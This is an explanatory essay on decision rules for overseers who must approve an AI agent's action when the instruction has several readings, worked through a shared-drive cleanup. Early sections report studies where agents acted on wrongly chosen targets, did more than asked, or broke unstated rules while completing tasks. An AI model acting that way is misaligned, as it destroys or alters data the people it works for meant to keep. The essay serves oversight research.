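# Choosing safety criteria when an agent's intended behaviour is only known as a set of possibilities

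## An instruction with several readings

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a file system, a command line or an email account, so that it can carry out a task in many steps on someone's behalf. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. For example, "Free up space on the shared drive" does not specify any files. An agent with permission to delete can do lasting damage before anyone notices that it misread the instruction, so someone has to decide beforehand whether its proposed action is safe enough, given everything the speaker might have meant. A safety criterion is a rule for making that decision. Different criteria can give different answers even in small cases. Most are older than AI. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and policy analysts developed them for choices in which nobody could defend a single set of probabilities.

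Agents often get unclear instructions wrong. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (agents that write and run software) 69 kinds of routine maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and worded each job in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the agent and the model behind it, the agent touched something the user had not meant or did more than the job required. Vagueness about the target caused most of these errors. Agents that acted avoided both errors in 67.9 per cent of runs when the instruction named a unique object, but in only 8.6 per cent when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. The stakes made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained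 systems and 64.0 per cent on shared, live ones. These rates come mostly from small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, running with every confirmation prompt switched off.

Newer models have a related weakness. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks, both with complete instructions and with the goal, context or constraints left ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, in part because agents stopped to ask for information. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, which holds agents to rules that the instruction never disclosed and that they may have had no reason to suspect. Still, an agent can finish a task while breaking a rule, so someone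 who checks only whether the work got done would miss these failures too.

### The overseer's table

The overseer is the person or body that decides whether an agent may act and on what conditions, such as a manager, an IT department or a company's review board. The overseer works with a list of plans and a list of readings. A plan is what the agent would do, and a plan that covers every situation the agent might meet is called a policy. A reading is one precise interpretation of what the speaker intended. It can be a utility function, which scores each plan by how well it serves that intention, or a set of acceptable outcomes, which only sorts plans into good enough and not good enough.

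The plans and readings form a table, with a row for each plan, a column for each reading, and a value in each cell. A criterion turns this table into a decision, which may be one plan, a shortlist of permitted plans, or a refusal to let the agent act.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), a paper about public policy, gives the general form of the problem. A decision-maker has a choice set C of actions, a state space S that lists every way things might be, and a welfare function w(c, s) for how good action c is in state s. The decision-maker wants the action that maximises w(c, s*), where s* is the true state, but does not know s*. A criterion converts w(c, s) into a function of c alone, which the decision-maker can maximise without knowing s*. Two ways to do this are to average over the states and to keep only each action's lowest value, which is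 the step behind worst-case guarantees.

In Manski's applications, the states are facts about the world, such as how patients respond to a treatment, and society supplies the welfare function. An agent's overseer is often unsure of the welfare function itself. The same mathematics applies, because a state can be anything that determines how good each action is, including "the speaker meant old projects". In both cases, the table covers only the possibilities that somebody thought to list, and Manski grants that decision theory does not address the others. An overseer who applies a criterion faithfully can still approve a disaster if the list omits the true reading, so how the overseer draws up the list matters as much as the criterion.

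### What "a set of possibilities" can mean

Suppose the instruction is to book a meeting room, and three rooms are still possible. If the speaker said "any room on the second floor", the set of three is a permission, and the agent satisfies the instruction by booking any of them. If the speaker said "the usual room" and the agent cannot tell which of the three that is, the same set represents a hidden intention, and two of the rooms are wrong. The agent may instead have booking records showing that this speaker takes the corner room between half and four fifths of the time, depending on which months are counted. These records provide more information than a list of rooms but not enough to fix a single probability, so they give the agent a set of probability distributions over the rooms.

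Mistaking a hidden intention for a permission is the more harmful error. The agents tested by Ji and colleagues made it repeatedly. When several objects fitted the description, they picked a plausible one and acted on it, as though any would do. The opposite error, mistaking a permission for a hidden intention, is mostly an annoyance, and it can occur in the marking of such tests. The researchers defined a single correct action for each task, and they acknowledge that an agent may occasionally have received no credit for a defensible alternative.

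When an instruction has several readings, each a set of acceptable outcomes, it involves both permission and hidden intention. Suppose one reading accepts outcomes a and b, and another accepts b and c. The speaker means one of these readings and is indifferent between the outcomes it accepts, but the agent does not know which reading is meant. Outcome b is in both sets, so a plan that leads to b is safe under either reading, and the overseer can approve it without judging which reading is likelier. An overseer who mistook the instruction for one broad permission would merge the sets into {a, b, c} and might approve a, which fails if the speaker meant {b, c}.

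Suppose the sets shrink to {a} and {c}, which have no member in common. Outcome a is right only under one reading, c only under the other, and b under neither, so no plan is safe under both. Manski describes the same problem with two actions and two states: if A is better in one state and B in the other, maximising welfare is "logically impossible", and the most anyone can do is look for a reasonable way to choose. While the sets overlapped, the overseer could stay inside the overlap. With no overlap, approving a, approving c and refusing both are all defensible, so the overseer needs a criterion that supplies a stated reason for picking one of them.

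Acceptable sets give a criterion very little information, though. If the overseer has probabilities for the readings and considers both errors equally bad, the plan that fits the more likely reading is better. Without probabilities, the table gives no reason to prefer plan a or plan c, since each succeeds under one reading and fails under the other. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) discusses this kind of scoring, in which a correct decision scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. On this scale, destroying evidence is as bad as leaving a disk half-cleared. Utilities can represent the difference in severity. They also allow for compromise, since a plan that nobody asked for may serve one reading nearly as well as plan a and the other nearly as well as plan c.

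### The shared drive

An office manager tells an agent to free up space on the shared drive. Under reading 1, the manager wants the agent to delete files that nobody has opened for a year. Under reading 2, the manager wants old projects archived. Under reading 3, only duplicates may go, because everything else is under legal hold, meaning that the company has to preserve it as possible evidence in a lawsuit. The agent can propose six plans, with these illustrative values:

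| Plan | Reading 1: delete unopened files | Reading 2: archive old projects | Reading 3: only duplicates may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove duplicates | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Compress old projects | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Delete unopened files | 100 | 30 | −80 |
| Archive old projects | 20 | 90 | −30 |

Doing nothing scores 0, and the other actions are scored relative to it. Deleting unopened files scores 100 if the manager wanted exactly that (reading 1). It scores 30 if the manager wanted archiving (reading 2), since the space is free but some of the projects are permanently lost, and −80 if the files were evidence under a legal hold (reading 3). Archiving also breaches the hold, but the files survive, so it scores −30. Compressing old projects isn't what the manager wanted under any reading, but it frees a good deal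 of space and destroys nothing, so it scores 70 under reading 1 and 60 under reading 2. Under reading 3 it scores 0, because the trouble caused by altering the files cancels the gain. Emptying the bins helps a little under readings 1 and 2 and does slight harm under reading 3, since someone may have thrown away a file that the company has to keep.

All these values share one scale, so a loss of 80 under reading 3 counts as bigger than a gain of 70 under reading 1. Somebody has to make that judgement before anyone can add or compare values across columns, and the manager and the legal department might well make it differently.

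The table also shows that whether a safe plan exists depends partly on how much the overseer demands. If only the best plan under each reading is acceptable, the three acceptable sets are {delete}, {archive} and {remove duplicates}, and their overlap is empty. If a score of 10 is good enough, removing duplicates is the only plan acceptable under all three readings. At a threshold of 5, emptying the bins also becomes acceptable under all three, and at 0, so do compressing and doing nothing.

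The overseer could list readings 1 and 2 by interpreting the manager's words, but reading 3 depends on the legal hold, which those words don't mention. Huang and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the information supports several reasonable interpretations, from missingness, where a key requirement is absent. They found that missing information lowered the share of runs that both finished the task and kept to the rules more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. An agent that considered only what "free up" could mean would list only readings 1 and 2, and deleting unopened files has no negative entry in those two columns.

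### Averages and the weights behind them

The most familiar criterion is an average. The overseer gives each reading a probability p, multiplies each value u by the probability of its reading, and adds up:

E(plan) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃

The result is the plan's expected value, and the overseer approves the plan with the highest. Equal weights put compressing first, with (70 + 60 + 0) / 3 = 43.3. Suppose instead that the overseer is fairly sure of reading 1 and sets the weights at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Deleting then scores 80 + 4.5 − 4 = 80.5 and comes out well ahead of compressing, at 65. Two further sets of weights produce two further winners:

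| Weights (readings 1, 2, 3) | Remove duplicates | Duplicates and bins | Compress | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 10 | 15 | **43.3** | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 10 | 19.3 | 65 | **80.5** | 28 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 10 | 18.5 | 55 | 26 | **71** |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | **10** | 6.5 | 6.5 | −65.5 | −21.5 |

Smaller shifts in probability can also change which plan leads. If reading 2 stays at 0.15 and weight moves from reading 1 to reading 3, deleting stays ahead until the probability of a legal hold reaches about 0.19, after which compressing leads. An overseer could sensibly estimate the chance of a hold at between 5 and 30 per cent and still not know which plan to approve.

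The case for averaging is strong when the weights have a basis. If a log of a thousand similar requests records what people turned out to want, it would be unreasonable to ignore it. Averaging also has support in theory, because the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. However, the theorem does not determine which distribution an overseer should use. Manski points out that Savage's probabilities are constructs derived from a pattern of choices and need not correspond to reality.

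Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how one counts the readings. Suppose we split reading 1 of the shared-drive instruction into four close variants (files unopened for twelve months, for thirteen, and so on) with the same values, and weight all six readings equally. Deleting then rises from 16.7 to 58.3, just above compressing at 56.7, although we have learned nothing new about the manager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a uniform distribution as a precise description of his own uncertainty, and expected Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, to call it unjustifiable precision. The shared-drive example favours Kaplan's side.

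### Credal sets

A credal set is a middle option between one exact probability distribution and none at all. It is a closed convex set of distributions, used when the evidence doesn't justify any single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi named it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one exact distribution. A plan then has a range of expected values, one for each member.

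Suppose the overseer puts the probability of the legal hold at 5 to 30 per cent, keeps reading 2 at 15 per cent and assigns the remainder to reading 1. The expected value then ranges from 35.5 to 80.5 for deleting and from 47.5 to 65 for compressing, and stays at 10 for removing duplicates. Compressing beats removing duplicates across the whole range, but whether deleting beats compressing depends on the probability of the legal hold. A credal set can therefore settle some comparisons and leave others open, and the overseer needs a rule for the open ones.

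A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Levi required this because he thought a person torn between two distributions should not rule out in advance any way of settling the conflict, and he counted the averages among those ways. Including the averages can determine whether any committee member ranks compressing first. A member who is certain of reading 1 wants to delete, and one who is certain of reading 2 wants to archive. A compromise member, who gives the readings probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, ranks compressing first, at 64 against 58 for deleting and 62 for archiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Levi's argument for including the averages less than clear, and notes that two events may be dependent under an average even when they are independent under both of the original distributions.

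The best-known counterexample to the claim that a careful person would always settle on one distribution is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. A credal set in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 represents what such a person knows, and a dislike of bets with unknown odds explains the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some experiments found the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and that one rival explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it.

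The statistician Peter Walley stressed a further distinction, between a correct probability that nobody has yet found and the absence of any determinate probability. The shared drive example includes both. Some fraction of drives at companies like this one are under legal hold, and an overseer who has not looked up that fraction could do so and narrow the range. But the manager may never have thought about archiving as opposed to deleting. If so, no research into what the manager meant will reduce the range to a single number, though talking to the manager might lead them to form an intention.

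### Where the tools come from

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, gave the problem its modern form in 1939. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, divides Wald's model into four parts: the available actions, the possible states, the loss that each action brings in each state, and an experiment that yields evidence about the state. Wald did not want the solution to depend on a prior distribution over the states. He saw many objections to such distributions, although he was willing to use them to prove theorems. He thought a statistician who declines to use one could reasonably choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. This rule is called maximin when it is stated in terms of values instead of losses. Wald later recognised the same structure in John von Neumann's theory of two-person games, with Nature as the opponent.

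Rival criteria soon followed. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician John Milnor compared several of them by their axioms. Savage's article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* appeared the same year. Teaching material such as TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) credits the pessimist's rule to Wald and the regret rule to Savage; regret is the amount by which a plan falls short of the best one available under the true reading. Savage is therefore known both for a rule that needs no probabilities and for the theorem in favour of having them. According to Giocoli, Savage wrote his 1954 book to rebuild conventional statistics on the new foundation. Savage admitted that this had failed, but economists still adopted the book's theory as their definition of rational choice.

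Philosophers and statisticians who doubted that definition developed imprecise probability. From the 1970s Levi argued that it can be rational to decline to give an exact probability. Even a person who is clear about their own opinions may judge that, on the available evidence, any exact figure would be, in his words, "unwarranted and arbitrary". Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, drew the mathematics together and popularised the name.

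Policy analysts in water supply, defence and climate adaptation have faced similar problems, which they describe as deep uncertainty. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision-making under deep uncertainty, defines it as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that relates actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into that model, or which consequences matter and how much. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it in the same three parts. An overseer can face all three with a single shared drive. It may be unclear whether the archive preserves the file dates that a court would want to see (the model), how likely a legal hold is (the probabilities), or whether the manager's wish for space or the lawyers' wish for caution should carry more weight (the values).

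The policy tradition also differs from decision theory in putting most of its work into building the decision table rather than starting from a finished one, according to Helgeson (2018) in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. He adds that some of its frameworks contain no recognisable rule for picking the best action. His example is a study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts began with a concrete plan, which was to leave the system as it was, and a threshold of a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the system would miss that threshold. This gave them a table with two states, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists had to estimate only two probabilities. The table is coarse, however, because "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and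 a severe drought.

The same procedure suits the shared drive. The overseer starts with the plan to delete unopened files, sets the threshold at doing no harm, and looks for readings under which the plan misses it. The plan misses it only under reading 3, so the overseer has reason to find out about the legal hold before asking whether the manager preferred deleting to archiving. Helgeson also describes how analysts alternate between revising the list of plans in light of the states that threaten them and revising the states in light of the new plans. Such revision can turn up plans like compressing old projects. An overseer who had started with only deleting, archiving and doing nothing would have had no plan that did well under readings 1 and 2 without a loss under reading 3.

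## Rules that exclude plans without choosing one

The overseer can rule out one plan in the shared-drive table without deciding what the manager meant. One plan dominates another if it scores at least as high under every reading and higher under at least one. Removing duplicates dominates doing nothing because it scores 10 under every reading, while doing nothing scores 0. Nobody who accepts the table has a reason to prefer doing nothing. The other five plans are not dominated. Emptying the bins, for instance, scores well below compressing under readings 1 and 2, but it scores 5 under reading 3, where compressing scores 0.

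Dominance takes no account of how likely the readings are. An overseer who can narrow the probabilities down to a credal set has three further rules to choose from, and each produces a shortlist. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, defines them side by side and applies them after removing the dominated plans. Write E_p(x) for the expected value of plan x under distribution p:

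- Interval dominance excludes x if some rival y has a lowest expected value above x's highest, that is, min E_p(y) > max E_p(x), with the minimum and maximum taken over the credal set.
- Maximality excludes x if some single rival y has E_p(y) > E_p(x) for every p in the credal set.
- E-admissibility excludes x unless the credal set contains at least one p for which E_p(x) ≥ E_p(y) for every rival y.

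Interval dominance compares one plan's worst case with another's best case, even when the two occur under different distributions. Maximality compares both plans under the same distribution, so it excludes every plan that interval dominance does and sometimes more. E-admissibility is stricter still. A maximal plan must at least match each rival under some distribution, which can differ between rivals, while an E-admissible plan must at least match all its rivals under a single distribution. Every E-admissible plan is therefore also maximal, and the two rules always agree when there are only two plans.

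### The shared drive under each rule

Suppose first that the overseer knows nothing about the probabilities and allows every distribution. Interval dominance and maximality then exclude no further plans, so five remain. E-admissibility excludes emptying the bins, which does not have the highest average under any distribution. It leaves removing duplicates, compressing, deleting and archiving, each of which had the highest average under one of the earlier sets of weights.

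Emptying the bins is not the best plan under any probability distribution over the three readings. Consider a lottery that removes duplicates with a 60 per cent chance and compresses otherwise. Its expected values under the three readings are 34, 30 and 6, against 20, 20 and 5 for emptying the bins, so the lottery is better under every distribution. Because the lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the values of its two plans, at least one of those plans must also beat emptying the bins under any given distribution. Maximality still keeps emptying the bins on the list, because no single plan beats it under every reading.

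Now suppose the manager's past requests justify a probability of at least 0.3 for each of readings 1 and 2, and the legal department puts the chance of a hold at no more than 0.1. The expected values then fall within these ranges:

| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Remove duplicates | 10 | 10 |
| Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 18.5 | 20 |
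| Compress old projects | 57 | 67 |
| Delete unopened files | 40 | 79 |
| Archive old projects | 36 | 69 |

All three rules now give the same shortlist. Compressing never scores below 57, which excludes the first three plans. Deleting scores highest when the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, archiving scores highest when they are 0.3, 0.7 and 0, and compressing scores highest in between.

This shortlist is peculiar from a safety standpoint because it leaves out removing duplicates, the only plan that does some good under every reading and no harm that emptying the bins would avoid. It retains the deletion plan, which scores −80 if the files are evidence. The rules use expected values, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 points lowers a plan's score by only 8. They exclude wasteful plans but can keep a dangerous one if its possible gains are large enough. An overseer who wants to limit harm has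 to add a separate rule for that.

### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes uses a coin whose probability of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent to show how the rules differ. None of his six options dominates another.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected values | First rule to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | none |
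| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | interval dominance |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | E-admissibility |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | maximality |

Option 4 cannot reach the 2.35 that option 5 guarantees. Option 6's range overlaps with all the others, but option 1 beats it whenever heads is less than 75 per cent likely, which is true throughout the credal set. Option 2 beats option 5 when heads is less than about 41 per cent likely, and option 3 beats it above 35 per cent, so at least one of them is always better, though not always the same one. A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of option 2 and an 80 per cent chance of option 3 beats option 5 whichever way the coin lands, with an expected value of 2.40. Yet Γ-maximin selects option 5, because its lowest expected value is the highest of the six.

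The rules also differ in how much computation they need. For n plans, interval dominance takes 2n calculations of a lowest or highest expected value, and maximality takes n² − n. For six plans, that is 12 calculations against 30, but for a thousand plans, which an agent could easily generate, it is 2,000 against 999,000. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first as a fast filter, since it never removes a plan that the stricter rules would keep.

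### Maximality or E-admissibility?

Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, thought maximality discarded information. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, describes two gambles on a hypothesis that could have any probability. One pays $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. The third option is to refuse both, for $0. Whatever the probability, one gamble has an expected value of at least $5, so refusing is never best. Levi then changes the payoffs to a $45 gain and a $55 loss. At even odds, each gamble now loses $5 on average, so refusing is best. E-admissibility therefore excludes refusal in the first case and permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both cases because it only compares options in pairs.

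Walley, who favoured maximality, pointed out that the rules coincide if the decision-maker can also choose any lottery over the options. Levi replied that such cases are the exception, and that if every lottery were always available, nobody would ever face a choice between just two things. An agent can generate a random number to choose between plans, but a manager may not accept a random draw as the reason for what happened to the files.

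Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) showed in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Walley's point holds for closed credal sets but can fail for others. If the set is closed, any option that is never best loses, under every distribution in the set, to some lottery over options that are sometimes best. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore agree on closed sets once lotteries are allowed. Their counterexample for other sets has three states and three acts: one pays 0.2 in every state, one pays 1 in the first state only, and the last pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. The credal set lacks part of its boundary, including the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), at which all three acts tie. Without that distribution the last act is never best, yet no lottery over the other two beats it under every distribution in the set. Adding the distribution changes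 which acts are E-admissible but not which are maximal. This matters little in practice, since an overseer can use closed sets, but it shows that comparing options in pairs can lose information that lotteries do not restore.

The case for maximality is about consistency. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, endorses a principle called union consistency: if you would choose steak from steak and fish, and steak from steak and chicken, you should still choose it when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this principle. With every distribution allowed, emptying the bins is E-admissible against removing duplicates alone and against compressing alone, but not against both together. If an agent brought its proposals in pairs, the overseer would permit emptying the bins in both pairs and then forbid it on seeing the full list. Levi accepts such reversals as a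 normal result of indeterminate probabilities, and this one looks right, because under every distribution at least one of the two rivals is better than emptying the bins. Still, maximality has the practical advantage that whenever it excludes a plan, the overseer can name a particular plan that is better under every distribution.

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event about whether people can ever tell which actions do the most good. It focused on critiques of a series of essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, who relies on maximality. Thornley (2026) revives the lottery argument in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which imagines a proposition whose probability could be anything from below 1 per cent to above 99. You can save 100 lives if it is true, save 100 if it is false, or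 save one life for certain. Maximality permits saving the one, because each bet does worse than that under some distribution. But choosing between the bets by coin toss saves an expected 50 lives under every distribution, so Thornley concludes that saving the single life is wrong.

Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, doubted that anyone must prefer the coin toss. Once the coin lands, the person holds one of the bets and does not prefer it to the sure life, so the preference for the toss lasts only until then. Thornley replied that randomising can be valuable in itself, as when a coin toss fairly decides which of two people receives a benefit. Another commenter objected that a lottery nobody has thought of is not really an option. That objection is weaker for an overseer with six listed plans, who can find the relevant lottery by calculation.

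### A licence without invented probabilities

With the narrowed credal set, the overseer can tell the agent that it may compress, delete or archive. The overseer can justify every refusal without making up a number. For example, removing duplicates is excluded because compressing has a higher expected value under every distribution the evidence allows. As Troffaes notes, under these rules a smaller credal set can shorten the shortlist but never add to it. Evidence that only rules out distributions will therefore never require the overseer to permit a plan that was previously excluded.

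Bradley distinguishes rejecting the options that are off a shortlist from endorsing every option on it. A vegetarian who rules out the meat dishes has not declared the rest of the menu equally good. Bradley thinks rules of this kind support only the rejections, and that no rule for imprecise probabilities yet justifies endorsing what remains. This is a problem for an overseer who treats the shortlist as a licence. Letting the agent pick freely from the three plans means accepting that it may delete the files, and the rule gives no assurance that deleting them is acceptable.

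The overseer could instead apply a second rule within the shortlist. Levi allows this, and one of his suggestions is to take the E-admissible option with the highest minimum expected value, which on the narrowed set means compressing. Bradley objects that, under this combination, adding an option can change the choice even when the new option isn't chosen. For example, suppose the choice is between £3 for certain and a bet on a coin of unknown bias that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Both are E-admissible, and the second rule selects the £3. If a second bet is added that loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails, the £3 is no longer best under any distribution, so the choice switches to the £10 bet. An agent that drafts its own list of plans could therefore change the outcome by adding one.

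### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Rules that only shortlist options are applied to one decision at a time, so they can allow a series of choices that together forgo a certain gain. The standard objection comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, gives a numerical example. The probability of some claim lies between 10 and 80 per cent. Bet A wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and bet B does the reverse. The expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits declining each bet, even though taking both guarantees a $5 gain. E-admissibility permits the same refusals, because the two rules agree when a decision has only two options. Γ-maximin is worse because, when applied to each bet separately, it requires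 declining both.

The loss here is a forgone gain. Schervish and colleagues proved that under each of maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin, no finite collection of bets that a person strictly prefers to not betting can add up to a certain loss. Still, it is a flaw in a theory of rational choice if someone following it can turn down free money.

Replying to Walley about a similar pair of bets, Levi argued that someone who expects both bets should treat them as one decision. Declining both is then worth $0 while another option is worth $5, so dominance excludes it. Levi thought that someone who does not expect the second bet has nothing to worry about, and that someone who is unsure can include that uncertainty in the calculation. This reply works for a person with a clear view of what is coming, but less well for a company in which different people review an agent's requests on different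 days and each refuses on defensible grounds. Such a company would do better to approve one policy for the whole run of requests, so that the gains and losses appear in one table.

### How much the rules permit

A plan stays on the shortlist if it does well enough under a single distribution in the credal set, however badly it does under the rest. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects to letting any single distribution keep a plan on the list. Suppose an action's expected value, relative to doing nothing, ranges from slightly below zero to a million. Maximality permits doing nothing, but if a little more evidence raises the lower end to slightly above zero, doing nothing becomes impermissible. Vinding finds it implausible that so little evidence should change the verdict when all the earlier evidence made no difference to it, especially as nobody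 can say exactly where a credal set ends.

The shared drive example has a cliff of this sort. Suppose the minimum weight for readings 1 and 2 stays at 0.3, and the legal department sets the chance of a hold at exactly 10 per cent. Deleting stays on the shortlist because it beats compressing by 61 to 60 at weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the chance of a hold is 11 per cent, compressing wins at every allowed set of weights, by 59.3 to 59.2 even at those most favourable to deleting, so the agent may no longer delete.

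One commenter defended maximality by asking what could make a distribution an outlier. Distributions enter the credal set because the evidence fails to rank them, so a rule that gave some of them less weight would use information the set does not contain. Vinding answered that people who can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones can probably also distinguish degrees of plausibility. He sketched a graded measure that divides the difference between the midpoints of two plans' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. On the narrowed credal set, this measure puts compressing ahead of deleting by 0.10 and ahead of archiving by 0.44.

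Clifton objects that adding the same background consequences to both plans can reverse the measure's ranking. Vinding himself gives an example. Under four distributions, plan A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and plan B has 0, 0, 0 and −2, so A's range is higher. Adding −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both plans makes B's range higher. Vinding suggests that this may be legitimate, because the background changes what we expect of each total outcome. For an overseer, it would mean that an unrelated job on the same server could change which plan ranks higher, even though the difference between the plans stayed the same under every distribution. Maximality avoids this problem because it depends only on those differences. The cliff is a real fault, but this repair creates a bigger problem than the one it fixes.

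Mogensen's paper shows how permissive maximality becomes when a credal set is wide. Donations to prevent malaria may affect population size, politics and even the risk of human extinction, in directions nobody can predict. If the credal set reflects that uncertainty, maximality permits giving to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that prevents malaria. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the comments on the summary that such a clearly false conclusion discredits the wide credal set behind it. Mogensen was also inclined to reject the conclusion, but suspected that the problem was the rule, which gives the pessimistic distributions too much influence. Michael St Jules, another commenter, worried that adjusting beliefs until they yield a welcome answer is motivated reasoning.

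Switching to E-admissibility would not help much. Bradley gives the example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second pays a tiny bonus whatever happens, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is nearly always far worse, but neither rule excludes it, because it is best if the coin can never land heads. Clifton made a related objection to Thornley's proposal to choose an action that is uniquely best under some distribution, which is that the same action may be terrible under another.

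An overseer is better placed than Mogensen's donor because they can easily resolve much of the uncertainty about a shared drive. If the legal department confirms a hold, removing duplicates is the only plan left under either rule. If it confirms there is no hold, compressing, deleting and archiving all remain, but the lowest possible score for deleting is then 30.

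## Worst-case guarantees and what they cost

The shortlisting rules do not limit harm. An overseer who wants to limit it can judge each plan by its lowest value under any reading in the set. A worst-case guarantee is a lower bound on a plan's value that holds under every reading. Removing duplicates guarantees a value of at least 10, compressing guarantees at least 0, and deleting guarantees only −80.

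Maximin is the rule that chooses the plan with the highest guarantee. Write u(x, r) for the value of plan x under reading r:

maximin: choose the x with the highest min u(x, r), taking the minimum over all readings r

In the shared drive example, maximin picks removing duplicates, which gives the manager 10 points whatever they meant. The best plan under reading 1 was worth 100, so removing duplicates falls 90 points short. It falls 80 points short under reading 2 and matches the best plan under reading 3. These shortfalls measure how conservative the choice is. It also helps to compare removing duplicates with compressing, which guarantees 10 fewer points but scores 60 more under reading 1 and 50 more under reading 2.

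Γ-maximin is the corresponding rule for an overseer with a credal set. (Γ is a traditional symbol for the set.) With E_p(x) again standing for the expected value of plan x under distribution p, the rule is:

Γ-maximin: choose the x with the highest min E_p(x), taking the minimum over all p in the credal set

When the credal set is narrowed to cap the probability of a legal hold at 0.1, Γ-maximin picks compressing, whose lowest expected value, 57, is the highest among the six plans. Troffaes points out that Γ-maximin and maximin coincide under complete ignorance, because the worst distribution can then put all its weight on a plan's worst reading. Maximin led to such a cautious choice for the shared drive because it allowed reading 3 to have all the weight.

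Very little evidence is enough to prevent that. Suppose the overseer knows nothing about the relative chances of readings 1 and 2 and can say only that the probability of a hold is at most h. The lowest expected value of compressing is then 60 × (1 − h), which is above 10 as long as h is below 5/6. An overseer who follows Γ-maximin should therefore prefer compressing even if they can say only that a hold is no more than 80 per cent likely.

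### The worst reading, the worst distribution and bad luck

Maximin scores a plan by its average result under the worst reading, and Γ-maximin by its average under the worst distribution over readings. Neither accounts for bad luck, the chance that a plan goes wrong even when the overseer has the right reading and the right probabilities. Suppose that under reading 1 compressing scores 80 in 49 runs out of 50, but in the other run the software crashes and ruins the projects, for a score of −420. Both rules use only the average, 70, which is the figure in the table.

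A common measure of bad luck is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst fraction τ of cases. With τ at 5 per cent, the CVaR of compressing is −120. If −420 already accounts for everything the overseer dislikes about a crash, including it in the average is defensible. An overseer who wants to limit how badly any single run can go also needs a measure like CVaR.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue that a safe system has to guard against both wrong probabilities and bad luck. They write that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility average over outcomes and so "may accept a known but severe risk". CVaR guards against severe outcomes but depends on a distribution that may be wrong. Their rule counts only the part of each loss above a threshold and minimises the expected excess under the worst distribution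 in the credal set. The user sets the size of the credal set and the fraction τ. With τ at 1, the rule is Γ-maximin, which reduces to ordinary averaging if the set contains a single distribution. As τ approaches 0, the rule becomes maximin over every outcome that is possible under some distribution in the set.

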